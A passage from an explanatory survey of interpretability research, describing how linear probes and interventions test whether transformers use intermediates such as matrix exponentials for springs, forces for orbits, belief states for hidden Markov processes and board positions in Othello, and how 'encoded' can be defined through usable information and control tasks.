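where the frequency ω determines how fast the weight oscillates and the damping γ how fast the motion dies away. Without damping, the acceleration is always the same multiple of the position, so predicting one from the other is the line task again. The network's new task is to predict the next position and velocity from a series of earlier ones, taken at equal time steps Δt. Kantamneni and colleagues doubted that it would use the exact formula with sines and cosines that a physicist would write down. They considered three numerical methods instead.

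All three start from the fact that the rates of change of x and v are weighted sums of x and v. One can collect the weights in a table of four numbers, a matrix:

A = [0, 1; −ω², −2γ]

The semicolon separates the two rows. The first row gives the rate of change of x, which is v, and the second gives the rate of change of v. If s stands for the pair (x, v), the rate of change of s is A times s.

The simplest way to compute the next state is to assume that the rate of change stays the same for the whole step, which gives s + AΔt·s. A *linear multistep method* improves on this by also using the rates at earlier points, with fixed weights. In every version, the coefficients that depend on the spring come from AΔt, so this matrix is the intermediate.

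The rate of change itself changes, at a rate of A²s, and so on. A *Taylor expansion* takes this into account from the current state alone:

next s = s + AΔt·s + (AΔt)²s/2 + (AΔt)³s/6 + …

Its intermediates are the powers of AΔt. Kantamneni and colleagues used the third power, to keep this method distinct from the multistep one.

Continuing the sum forever gives the *matrix exponential*, exp(AΔt). This is again a matrix of four numbers, and multiplying the current state by it gives the exact next state for a step of any length.

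This example applies the three methods to an undamped spring with ω = 1, starting at position 1 with velocity 0, using a step of 0.5. It uses the simplest form of the multistep method and the Taylor expansion through the third-power term.

| Method | Intermediate | Its value | Predicted next (x, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | AΔt | [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0] | (1, −0.5) |
| Taylor expansion | (AΔt)³ | [0, −0.125; 0.125, 0] | (0.875, −0.479) |
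| Matrix exponential | exp(AΔt) | [0.878, 0.479; −0.479, 0.878] | (0.878, −0.479) |

The true next state is (0.878, −0.479). In the exponential, 0.878 is the cosine of 0.5 and 0.479 is the sine.

The approximate methods become very inaccurate over longer steps. Half a period for this spring is 3.14 units of time, after which the weight is at (−1, 0). The simple multistep formula gives (1, −3.14), and the Taylor expansion gives (−3.93, 2.03). The training data contained steps of up to a full period, so a network that relied on either method would often be badly wrong.

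Despite its name, the matrix exponential method can be used by a network that doesn't work out ω and Δt or compute an exponential. Two successive steps of a series are usually enough to determine the matrix that turns each state into the next, so the network can estimate this matrix from the data, much as it estimates the slope of a line, without forming A.

### What the undamped networks use

Kantamneni and colleagues trained another 25 networks, of the same sizes as before, on 5,000 series of 65 steps each. The frequency, the time step and the starting state varied from series to series. They then applied the four criteria to each method, with linear probes only. The first figure in each cell is for the undamped spring and the second for a damped one:

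| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (best score of any network) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Explained variance (highest share) | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Intervention (share of networks that beat guessing) | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

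For the undamped spring, the matrix exponential has the best result in every row of the table, but the other two methods also do well. Someone who tested only the multistep method might have taken its probe score of 0.66 and correlation of 0.73 as evidence that the model uses it.

The three intermediates all depend only on ω and Δt, and except in special cases each one determines the other two. If a network encodes one of them, a probe can therefore partly recover the others.

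We can estimate the size of this effect by fixing ω at 1 and letting the time step range evenly over a full period. The exponential then contains only the sine and cosine of Δt, while AΔt contains Δt itself. A linear probe given only the sine and cosine can predict Δt with an R-squared of 0.61 and the third power with an R-squared of 0.60. The networks' scores for these two intermediates were 0.66 and 0.67. The comparison is rough because the frequency also varied in the training data, but a network that used only the exponential could plausibly produce most of both scores.

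Kantamneni and colleagues checked this more directly by generating artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential and probing them for the other two intermediates. The scores for encoding and explained variance were close to those of the real networks, so the researchers suspect that the networks use only the matrix exponential and that the evidence for the other methods is a by-product.

The check shows that the exponential is enough to explain its rivals' scores. The reverse does not hold in the simplified case, at least for a linear probe. Given only Δt, the probe can predict the sine with an R-squared of 0.61, but the cosine with an R-squared of 0, so a network that held only AΔt would be unlikely to give 0.84 for the exponential. The probes therefore favour the exponential, but only because its score is higher, and relying on such a comparison would be risky if the candidates were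 more alike.

The interventions behind the figures in the table are fairly weak, so they don't settle the matter. Kantamneni and colleagues overwrote a hidden state with what the reverse probe predicts from the *correct* value of an intermediate, and checked whether the network still did better than always guessing the average. This tests whether the intermediate is all the network needs from that state. The definition calls for pairing an input with a different value of the intermediate, which this test never does. Beating the average is also a low bar. With AΔt, 11 of the 25 networks cleared it, and on a strict reading of "if and only if" these would count as using the multistep method as well.

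In a further experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues did change the intermediates. They multiplied the time step by a random factor, recalculated the intermediates, wrote the corresponding hidden states into the network, and checked whether it predicted as if the data had the new time step. They report results for two 4-layer networks. The multistep and Taylor intermediates explained the hidden states better in one of these than in any other network, and the exponential intermediates did so in the other. The exponential ones gave the smallest errors in both, and changing the frequency gave similar results.

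This is the best evidence in the study, because it can also rule out some methods that nobody listed. The position of an undamped spring obeys an exact rule that needs no velocities:

next x = 2cos(ωΔt) · current x − previous x

The cosine in this rule is one of the numbers in the exponential, so a network that used the rule would pass part of any probe test for the exponential. In the example, the current position is 1 and the previous one was 0.878. If an experimenter changes the time step inside the network from 0.5 to 1, the exponential gives a next position of 0.540, and this rule gives 2 × 0.540 − 0.878 = 0.203.

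Whether a transformer could learn such a rule depends on its architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) point out that attention takes weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A single attention head followed only by a linear output therefore can't add one past value and subtract another, and it smooths out oscillations that it should reproduce. The networks of Kantamneni and colleagues also have MLPs, and most have several layers, so this restriction doesn't prevent them from learning the rule.

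Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformer is "likely" using the matrix exponential, but say their experiments do not rule out that it also uses other methods. That seems right for the undamped spring, though 7 of the 25 networks failed even the weaker intervention.

### Damping

The results are much less clear for the damped oscillator. The best encoding score for the exponential falls from 0.84 to 0.54, just above the multistep method's 0.51, and the two correlate equally with performance. All three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues report no intervention figures for this case.

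They offer three explanations. The networks may use a method that isn't on the list. Or they may need less precision, because a damped spring comes to rest by itself; the encodings do weaken as the series goes on. Or the intermediates may be harder to store, since damping leaves fewer of their entries constant or equal to one another. The exponential, for instance, has four different entries instead of three.

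These are hard to choose between because the damped and undamped experiments differ in more than the damping. The damped series have 32 steps instead of 65, and their longest time step is a thirteenth of a period instead of a full one. For ω = 1 that is 0.48, about the step in the worked example, where the Taylor expansion was off by only 0.003. Short steps make the approximate methods workable, but they also make the candidates harder to tell apart, because the sine of a small number is almost the number itself. The exponential and the multistep method should therefore score similarly whichever one the network uses. Training on undamped springs with equally short steps would show how much of the change is due to damping.

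One behavioural result does suggest that the networks use a numerical method. Networks trained only on oscillating springs could also predict the motion of springs damped strongly enough to return to rest without oscillating. The exact formula for this motion lacks the sines and cosines in the formula for oscillating springs, so a network that had learned the oscillating formula would not be expected to succeed. All three numerical methods apply unchanged to both cases, so the result doesn't favour one over another.

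Later studies have found other methods that could belong on the list. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes small transformers that combine several successive measurements into one description of the system's state, then use counts of which states follow which to estimate where the system will go next. Duthé and colleagues also found that attention can combine successive measurements this way, but in systems that the network can observe only in part. The spring networks receive both position and velocity, so they have less need to reconstruct the state.

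### Orbits, energy and a known parameter

The problem of correlated candidates returns in experiments on planets. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers to predict the next position of a planet and compared two possible methods. A network could calculate the gravitational force at each moment, as Newton would, or it could fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue the curve, as Kepler would. They varied how many past positions the network could see and probed for the intermediates of both methods. The R-squared values, for the best layer, were roughly:

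| Intermediate | 2 positions visible | 100 positions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network computes forces, as in Newton's account, when its context is short, and fits an ellipse, as in Kepler's, when its context is long. As with the spring, probes can still read the less well encoded quantity with high accuracy, and for a similar reason. The sun's pull is the same in all their data, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, and the position and velocity together determine the ellipse. A network that tracks the planet's motion well must therefore hold much of the information a probe needs to recover both. The reversal between the two columns is suggestive, and harder to explain as a by-product of this tracking than a single high score would be. But Liu and colleagues used only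 linear probes, so they have shown which quantity is better encoded but not whether the network uses it to make predictions.

They were responding to Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), who reached a negative conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* without probing hidden states. Their transformer, with 109 million weights, predicted orbits with an R-squared above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that already worked with Newton's laws should learn this easily, but theirs did not. When they searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of these did not involve distance. Vafa and colleagues chose this method partly because, when several candidate states are readable, an ordinary probe cannot show which one the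 network uses.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the extra training had destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its hidden states. On orbits unlike those in training, the probe's force predictions correlated with the true values at 0.91. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the retrained network.

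This is good evidence that further training is a poor way to find out what a network had encoded, but weaker evidence that the network uses the force to predict orbits. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R-squared of at most 0.83, which is below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for the force in networks they believe *don't* use it. The figures aren't exactly comparable because the networks and test orbits differ, but a correlation of 0.91 seems compatible with the network either using the force or not.

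Energy is another natural candidate, because it stays constant while an undamped system moves. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that language models given a series of measurements from a physical system have internal features that correlate with its energy, and that their predictions are especially sensitive to these features. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) used an intervention to test whether a small network uses energy to make its predictions. They trained the network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one, and a linear probe recovered the energy with an R-squared of 1.00. They then ran interchange interventions along the probe's direction and found a correlation of −0.01 between the difference in energy between the two runs and the resulting change in the prediction.

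To check that the swap had an effect, Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same hidden states to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends on its energy. This output did follow the swapped energy, with a correlation of 0.97. They take this to show that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. But they added this output to the network, so its response shows only that the swap changes the energy that a later step could read.

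The near-zero correlation for the original network could also be misleading. More energy means faster motion, to the right on some runs and to the left on others, so if the measured change in the prediction is signed, the effects could cancel out in the average. Still, the result is plausible. The pendulum's current position and velocity already determine its next ones, so this network can predict them without using the energy, whereas a network that extends a line needs the slope or something equivalent.

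The cleanest interventions are possible when the experimenter supplies the quantity. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) trains a transformer with only 8,304 weights on sequences that follow the rule

next x = r·x(1 − x)

and gives it the value of r at the start. Since r is part of the input, it is not an intermediate in the sense of the definition. But attention has to carry it to the place where the prediction happens, and there the researchers can replace what attention delivers with what it delivers for a different r, while the earlier values of x stay the same. They can also check the result against a run in which the network really did receive the other r, a comparison that nobody can make so directly for a slope the network has inferred. The swaps did carry the effect of r into the prediction, but the layer where this happened differed between networks that had the same design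 and training data and differed only in their random starting point.

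## Belief states and board positions

The networks that extended lines could work out the slope exactly because their data had no noise. Usually, however, the observations leave some doubt about a hidden variable of the data. A network can then at most compute a belief state, which gives each possible value a probability. In a board game, the moves fully determine the position, but the position can be described in several ways. In both cases, the result of a probing experiment depends heavily on which variable the researchers choose to probe for.

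### Updating a belief by hand

The standard setting for belief states is the *hidden Markov model*, a process that is always in one of several states an observer can't see. At each step it produces an observation, then stays in its state or moves to another. The probabilities of each observation and each next state depend only on the current state.

A hypothetical machine has two states, high and low, and at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It shows a 1 with probability 0.8 in the high state and 0.2 in the low state, and otherwise shows a 0. An observer who knows these probabilities considers both states equally likely at the start, then sees a 1 followed by a 0.

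After the 1, the probability of the high state is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The machine may switch states before the next observation, which lowers the probability to

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

The high state shows a 0 with probability 0.2 and the low state with probability 0.8, so after the 0 the probability of the high state is

0.74 × 0.2 / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 0.42

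The observer's belief state is now 0.42 for high and 0.58 for low.

The second update used the number 0.80 and the new observation, but not the observation that had led to 0.80. The same is true of every later update. Two pasts that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for everything that can follow, and an ideal predictor can forget the past and keep only the belief. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. If b is the current belief in the high state, then

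probability that the next observation is 1 = 0.26 + 0.48b

which is about 0.46 in the example. This has the form Y = g(I), without the input X, so the belief is a bottleneck.

The belief and the machine's true state are different variables, and a probe gives different results for them. Suppose the correct belief after one observation is either 0.8 or 0.2, and a network's hidden state holds it exactly. A linear probe for the belief gets an R-squared of 1. A linear probe for the true state, coded as 1 or 0, gets at most 0.36, which is the limit for any network because one observation in five is misleading. A researcher who had only the second result might wrongly conclude that the network tracks the machine poorly.

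### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in small transformers that they trained to predict the next token of such processes. The networks had 4 layers and 64 numbers in each hidden state. One process, Mess3, has three tokens and three states, so each belief is a set of three probabilities, which one can plot as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible inputs form a fractal. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden states reproduced this fractal closely.

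The probe did not create this pattern by itself. When Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe put every input near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

But in Mess3, the belief can't be separated from the prediction. Each state has a different most likely token, which it produces with probability 0.77, and it produces each of the other two with probability 0.11. The probability of a token is therefore a constant plus a fixed multiple of the belief in the state most likely to produce it. A network that predicts well must have these probabilities in some form at the end, and the belief can be calculated from them.

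The other process in the study was designed to separate beliefs from next-token predictions. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. After the first random bit, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first one was. The first bit still matters for the bit after that, so the belief has to include it. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of different inputs with the distances between the correct beliefs, and found an R-squared of 0.95. When they used the distances between the correct next-token predictions instead, it was 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token.

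For this process, however, no single layer represented the beliefs linearly. The probe could recover them only from the hidden states of all the layers together. Such a probe may compute a quantity that the network itself never computes, so it is unclear where, or whether, the network represents the beliefs. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts this process perfectly without one.

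The belief also depends on how the researcher describes the process, because infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences. For example, splitting the machine's high state into two identical copies would not change the observations, but the belief would then consist of three numbers. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the beliefs defined by the smallest model of the process. They ran no interventions, and say they have not tested whether the networks use the beliefs to update their predictions.

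### Belief states in pretrained models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, ran interventions on ordinary language models not trained on these processes. Each prompt contained one long sequence of observations, from which the model had to infer both the process's probabilities and its current state. The study tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 75 processes. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knows the probabilities from the start.

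Dai and colleagues trained linear probes on one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B, to predict the ideal observer's belief. They gave the probes only the directions along which the hidden states vary most. For a process with three states, 243 of these directions were enough to recover the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences whose beliefs favoured different states. They ran the model on one sequence and overwrote the hidden state at the last position with information from the other. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy by counting a swap as successful if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the other sequence's belief. They tried replacing the whole hidden state, replacing only its main directions, and making the smallest change that would make the probe's output match the other belief.

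All three interventions could steer the model's predictions, but not at every layer where the probe worked. In a process with noisy observations and slowly changing states, the probe had a high R-squared in layers 0 to 2, yet even replacing the whole hidden state there had little effect. One likely reason is that later layers can still use attention to fetch the original observations from earlier positions and combine them again. If so, the output depends on the belief computed in those later layers rather than the one the probe reads in layers 0 to 2.

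In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe for the belief also did well, but the interventions failed completely. Dai and colleagues treat this as a second case of a quantity that a probe can read but the model does not use. A simpler explanation may be their measure, which compares the output with the prediction that follows from the belief rather than with the model's own prediction for the other sequence. OLMo-2-1B predicts these processes poorly, so even a perfect transfer of its internal state could score badly.

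Dai and colleagues also compared the belief with other variables the model might use. One was a prediction based only on the latest observation. Probes could read this prediction easily in every process the researchers compared. In the slow, noisy process, however, changing it had almost no effect on the output, while changing a weighted sum of the last four observations had a much stronger effect. Partly for this reason, Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate an ideal observer's belief from a limited window of recent observations, rather than updating a belief step by step.

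Probes have great difficulty separating these two possibilities. In the example of the machine, the belief after two observations is

0.08 + 0.34 × first observation + 0.50 × second observation

This weighted sum gives the correct belief for all four sequences, including 0.42 for a 1 followed by a 0. A linear probe could therefore compute the belief even if the network stored only copies of the two observations. After three observations, no weighted sum is exact, but the best one still has an R-squared of about 0.98.

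Dai and colleagues found a weighted sum of recent observations in a small transformer trained on a single process with three states. The sum's final weights almost matched those of the best linear prediction from the last eight observations. The network is similar to those of Shai and colleagues, though it has only one layer. It can reasonably be described as holding either an approximate belief or a weighted record of recent observations, since the two are nearly the same variable over short sequences.

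### The colours of the Othello board

The best-known probe result that depended on the choice of variable comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

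The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it, and that network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

To see whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer, did well. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was enough:

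| Labels | Probe | Error rate in the best layer | Wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 13 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1 |
| Own, opponent's, empty | Linear | 0.4% | 0.3 |

On a network with random weights, both kinds of probe for black and white had error rates of at least 25%.

The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and which player is about to move. Ownership can be written as +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white. The disc is black if the product of the two numbers is +1 and white if it is −1. If a hidden state holds both numbers and all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two predicts the product better than guessing, so a linear probe for colour fails.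 A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply them.

The error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of squares are occupied, and these are easy to identify because, apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves. If the linear probe for black and white made all its mistakes on occupied squares, it got about 43% of the discs wrong, little better than tossing a coin.

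Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". This was true for the labels they used, but the network represented the same board linearly under different labels. A probe result always applies to a variable as labelled, so a failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

In hindsight the labels of Nanda and colleagues are the obvious ones because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. But black and white had also seemed obvious, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Their example is a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation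 of the distance or a linear representation of its square. The second description seems better, because the law of gravity uses the square, but a researcher who didn't know the law would have no reason to look for the square.

### Changing a disc inside the network

Both groups also tested whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the hidden states until their nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both missing and wrongly added moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

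They repeated the test with boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors was even lower, at 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, because no ordinary input could have produced these states.

Nanda and colleagues got about the same result with a much simpler method. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the linear probe's direction for "own" to the hidden state at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per board. Using the direction for "empty" to remove a disc left 0.02 errors per board.

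These interventions worked with both sets of labels, so they don't show which set the network uses. If black is about to move, changing a white disc to black is the same as changing an opponent's disc to an own disc. The two descriptions would predict different results if an experimenter could change only the network's record of whose turn it is. A network that used black and white would then predict the other player's moves, while a network that used own and opponent's discs could find legal moves without that record. Neither group reports such a test. But Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network also computes the board in these terms.

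### One board or many local rules

A network that uses a board may not use it for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the network first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may have an easier way to predict them. But it still uses the board late in the game, since changing a disc in the network's representation changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors per board compared with 1.99 without the intervention.

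The network also doesn't seem to compute the board as a person would, by updating it after each move. A layer can't use its own results from earlier positions, so updating the board this way through a full game would take about 60 layers, and the network has only 8. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one neuron that follows a very local rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's".

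To see how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict the activity of each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about individual squares. In layer 5, the trees gave an R-squared above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such line. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of the positions where another line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them.

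A network can have both a model of the board and a collection of local rules of thumb, though some people take findings like these to mean that it has only the rules. In the equation Y = g(X, I), the board is the intermediate I, and the rules describe how the network computes I and how the method g turns it into legal moves. If a program stored the board in one place and found legal moves by checking a long list of patterns, the board would still be its intermediate.

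There is fairly good evidence that the network has one main record of the board. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by editing the network's activations along the directions their linear probe reads, the predictions matched the new board almost without error. If the network also relied on a second record elsewhere, some predictions should still have matched the old board.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) argues that this record also has internal structure. A linear probe for the board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The paper's probe instead learns one code for each square and one for each label, and combines them. It matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters, and interventions based on it left almost no errors.

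The saving in parameters is weaker evidence of shared structure than it appears. Most of it is available for any set of linear probes, because only the differences between a square's three scores affect the result, so each square needs only two directions instead of three. The rest comes from describing the 64 squares with codes of 52 numbers instead of 64, as Lee and colleagues did, which is a modest compression. The codes are more suggestive, because when plotted they reflect the rows and columns of the board.

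### Defining a variable by its futures

All these studies begin with a variable the researchers chose. The theory behind belief states can avoid this choice. Two histories count as the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Shai and colleagues note that in a game such as Othello, this definition leads to board positions. If the players move at random, the position and whose turn it is determine the probabilities of all future moves, so the order in which the discs were placed doesn't matter.

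This definition would not have settled whether to label discs as black and white or as own and opponent's. Unless a player has had to pass, the number of discs on the board shows whose turn it is, so either description of the full board determines the other, and both group the same games together. The futures determine which pasts a predictor has to distinguish, but not how a network represents the distinction, and the success of a linear probe depends on that representation.

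The definition provides a useful test of behaviour, since a network that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study by Vafa and colleagues that applied this test to Othello networks. A network trained on championship games failed because it predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same position. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had also read the board less accurately from a championship network, misreading 9.4% of squares, or six per board.

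Part of this difference may come from the data rather than from a failure to learn. In championship games, the order of the moves can reveal something about the players, and so about what they will do next. The position is then not a sufficient summary of the past, and a good predictor should sometimes give the same move different probabilities in two games that reach the same position. This would not justify ruling out a legal move altogether.

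Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, define variables inside language models by how the model would answer possible follow-up tasks. They give a model a text to read and save its hidden state before choosing a follow-up task. For example, two texts might describe small programs that return the same number now but would return different numbers after one more instruction. A probe for the current answer can't tell the two apart. Ma and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for its answers over a whole set of follow-up tasks, and treat two states as equivalent if those probabilities are close. This comparison defines a variable of the computation because it uses the model's own answers. Shai and colleagues, in contrast, start from the process that generated the data.

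Ma and colleagues then asked whether the model keeps one summary for all the follow-up tasks or a separate one for each. They trained compressed codes of both kinds, and two in-between designs, and measured how many units of information each needed to describe the model's answers, including a penalty for the code's complexity. The shared code needed the fewest units. In Llama-3-8B it needed 1.19, compared with 1.48 for separate codes. When they moved part of the shared code from one run to another, the model's answer changed as intended in 91% of cases, compared with 72% for separate codes.

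The shared code did better only because it was simpler. For both kinds of code, the average difference between the original answers and those from the compressed states was 0.33, on a scale that can't go above 1. This is a large difference, so the codes must leave out much of what the model's answers depend on. Ma and colleagues also tested their method on 16 small networks whose design they knew. It identified 14 correctly, but it found a shared summary in one of the 12 networks that had none.

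Defining states by their futures still involves a choice, because researchers decide which follow-up tasks to include. If every task is to report a program's current number, two programs that differ only in their next instruction count as the same state. Adding a task that runs the instruction separates them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that new tasks may split their states further.

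## What a successful or failed probe shows

A probe can miss a quantity that is present. For example, a linear probe failed to find the colours of the Othello discs, although the hidden states contained everything needed to work them out. A linear probe can also find a quantity that the network never computed, such as the partial sum x + y in a network that has only copied x and y. How much weight to give either result depends partly on what "encoded" means.

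### A layer cannot add information

An obvious way to define "encoded" is by mutual information, but this measure provides no information about what a network has done. The *entropy* of a quantity is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to find out its value. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a hidden state and a quantity, and also showed that the measure has this limitation.

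When the network adds three digits and all 1,000 inputs are equally likely, the partial sum x + y has an entropy of about 4.03 bits. The input determines x + y, so it already carries all 4.03 bits. No function of the input can carry more information about a quantity than the input does (a theorem called the data-processing inequality). A layer's hidden states are a function of the input, so they carry at most 4.03 bits about x + y.

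Hidden states carry as much information about x + y as the input does, as long as different inputs always produce different hidden states, because x and y can then be recovered from the hidden state and added. The amount falls only if the network discards information. For example, a layer that held only the total x + y + z would carry about 1.03 bits about x + y. By this measure, a layer in which the network has just added x and y scores no higher than the input embeddings.

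Pimentel and colleagues prove the same for BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, provided that every word in every sentence gets a different vector, which is almost certain if we ignore rounding. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights that keeps its inputs distinct.

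Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can train. They see no difference between a probe that finds grammar in a hidden state and one that learns the grammatical task itself. But a perfect probe would then reveal facts only about the language.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence, and estimated how much information each gave about parts of speech in 11 languages. BERT's hidden states also identify the word, so they can't contain less information than the word alone. Yet BERT had the lower estimate in six languages, because even a strong probe with limited training data couldn't extract all of it. They therefore called for a rigorous definition of how easy it is to extract a quantity.

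### What "encoded" means

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had already proposed a suitable measure. The researcher first fixes a class of probes, such as all linear ones, that give a probability to each possible value of the quantity I. A probe's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Then

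usable information = lowest average surprise without the hidden state − lowest average surprise with it

where "lowest" refers to the best probe in the class. A quantity is encoded in a hidden state, for a given class of probes and a given range of inputs, to the extent that this difference is greater than zero. If the class contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. With suitable restrictions it becomes R-squared.

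In the earlier Othello example, the hidden state held two numbers whose product gives a disc's colour. An unrestricted probe can multiply them, so it gets 1 bit of usable information about the colour. The best linear probe can only guess, so it gets 0 bits. If a later layer multiplies the numbers and stores the product, a linear probe on that layer gets 1 bit. A network's processing can therefore increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information.

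Processing can also fail to make any information more usable. Hewitt imagines a box that replaces each hard logic puzzle in a set with a unique serial number. The serial number has the same mutual information with the solution as the puzzle does, but it makes the solution no easier to find.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on the direction of prediction. This is why a probe and a reverse probe can give very different scores for the same hidden state.

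Under this definition, the claim that "the partial sum is encoded" is precise but weak, because separate copies of x and y are enough to make it true. The probe's score is evidence about computation only when compared with what it would have been without the computation.

### Control tasks, description length and conditional probing

The earliest of these comparisons was meant to detect when a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned rather than from what the hidden states encode. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept the same tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these random tags. They call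 this second task a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the small neural network can do nearly as well by memorizing words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

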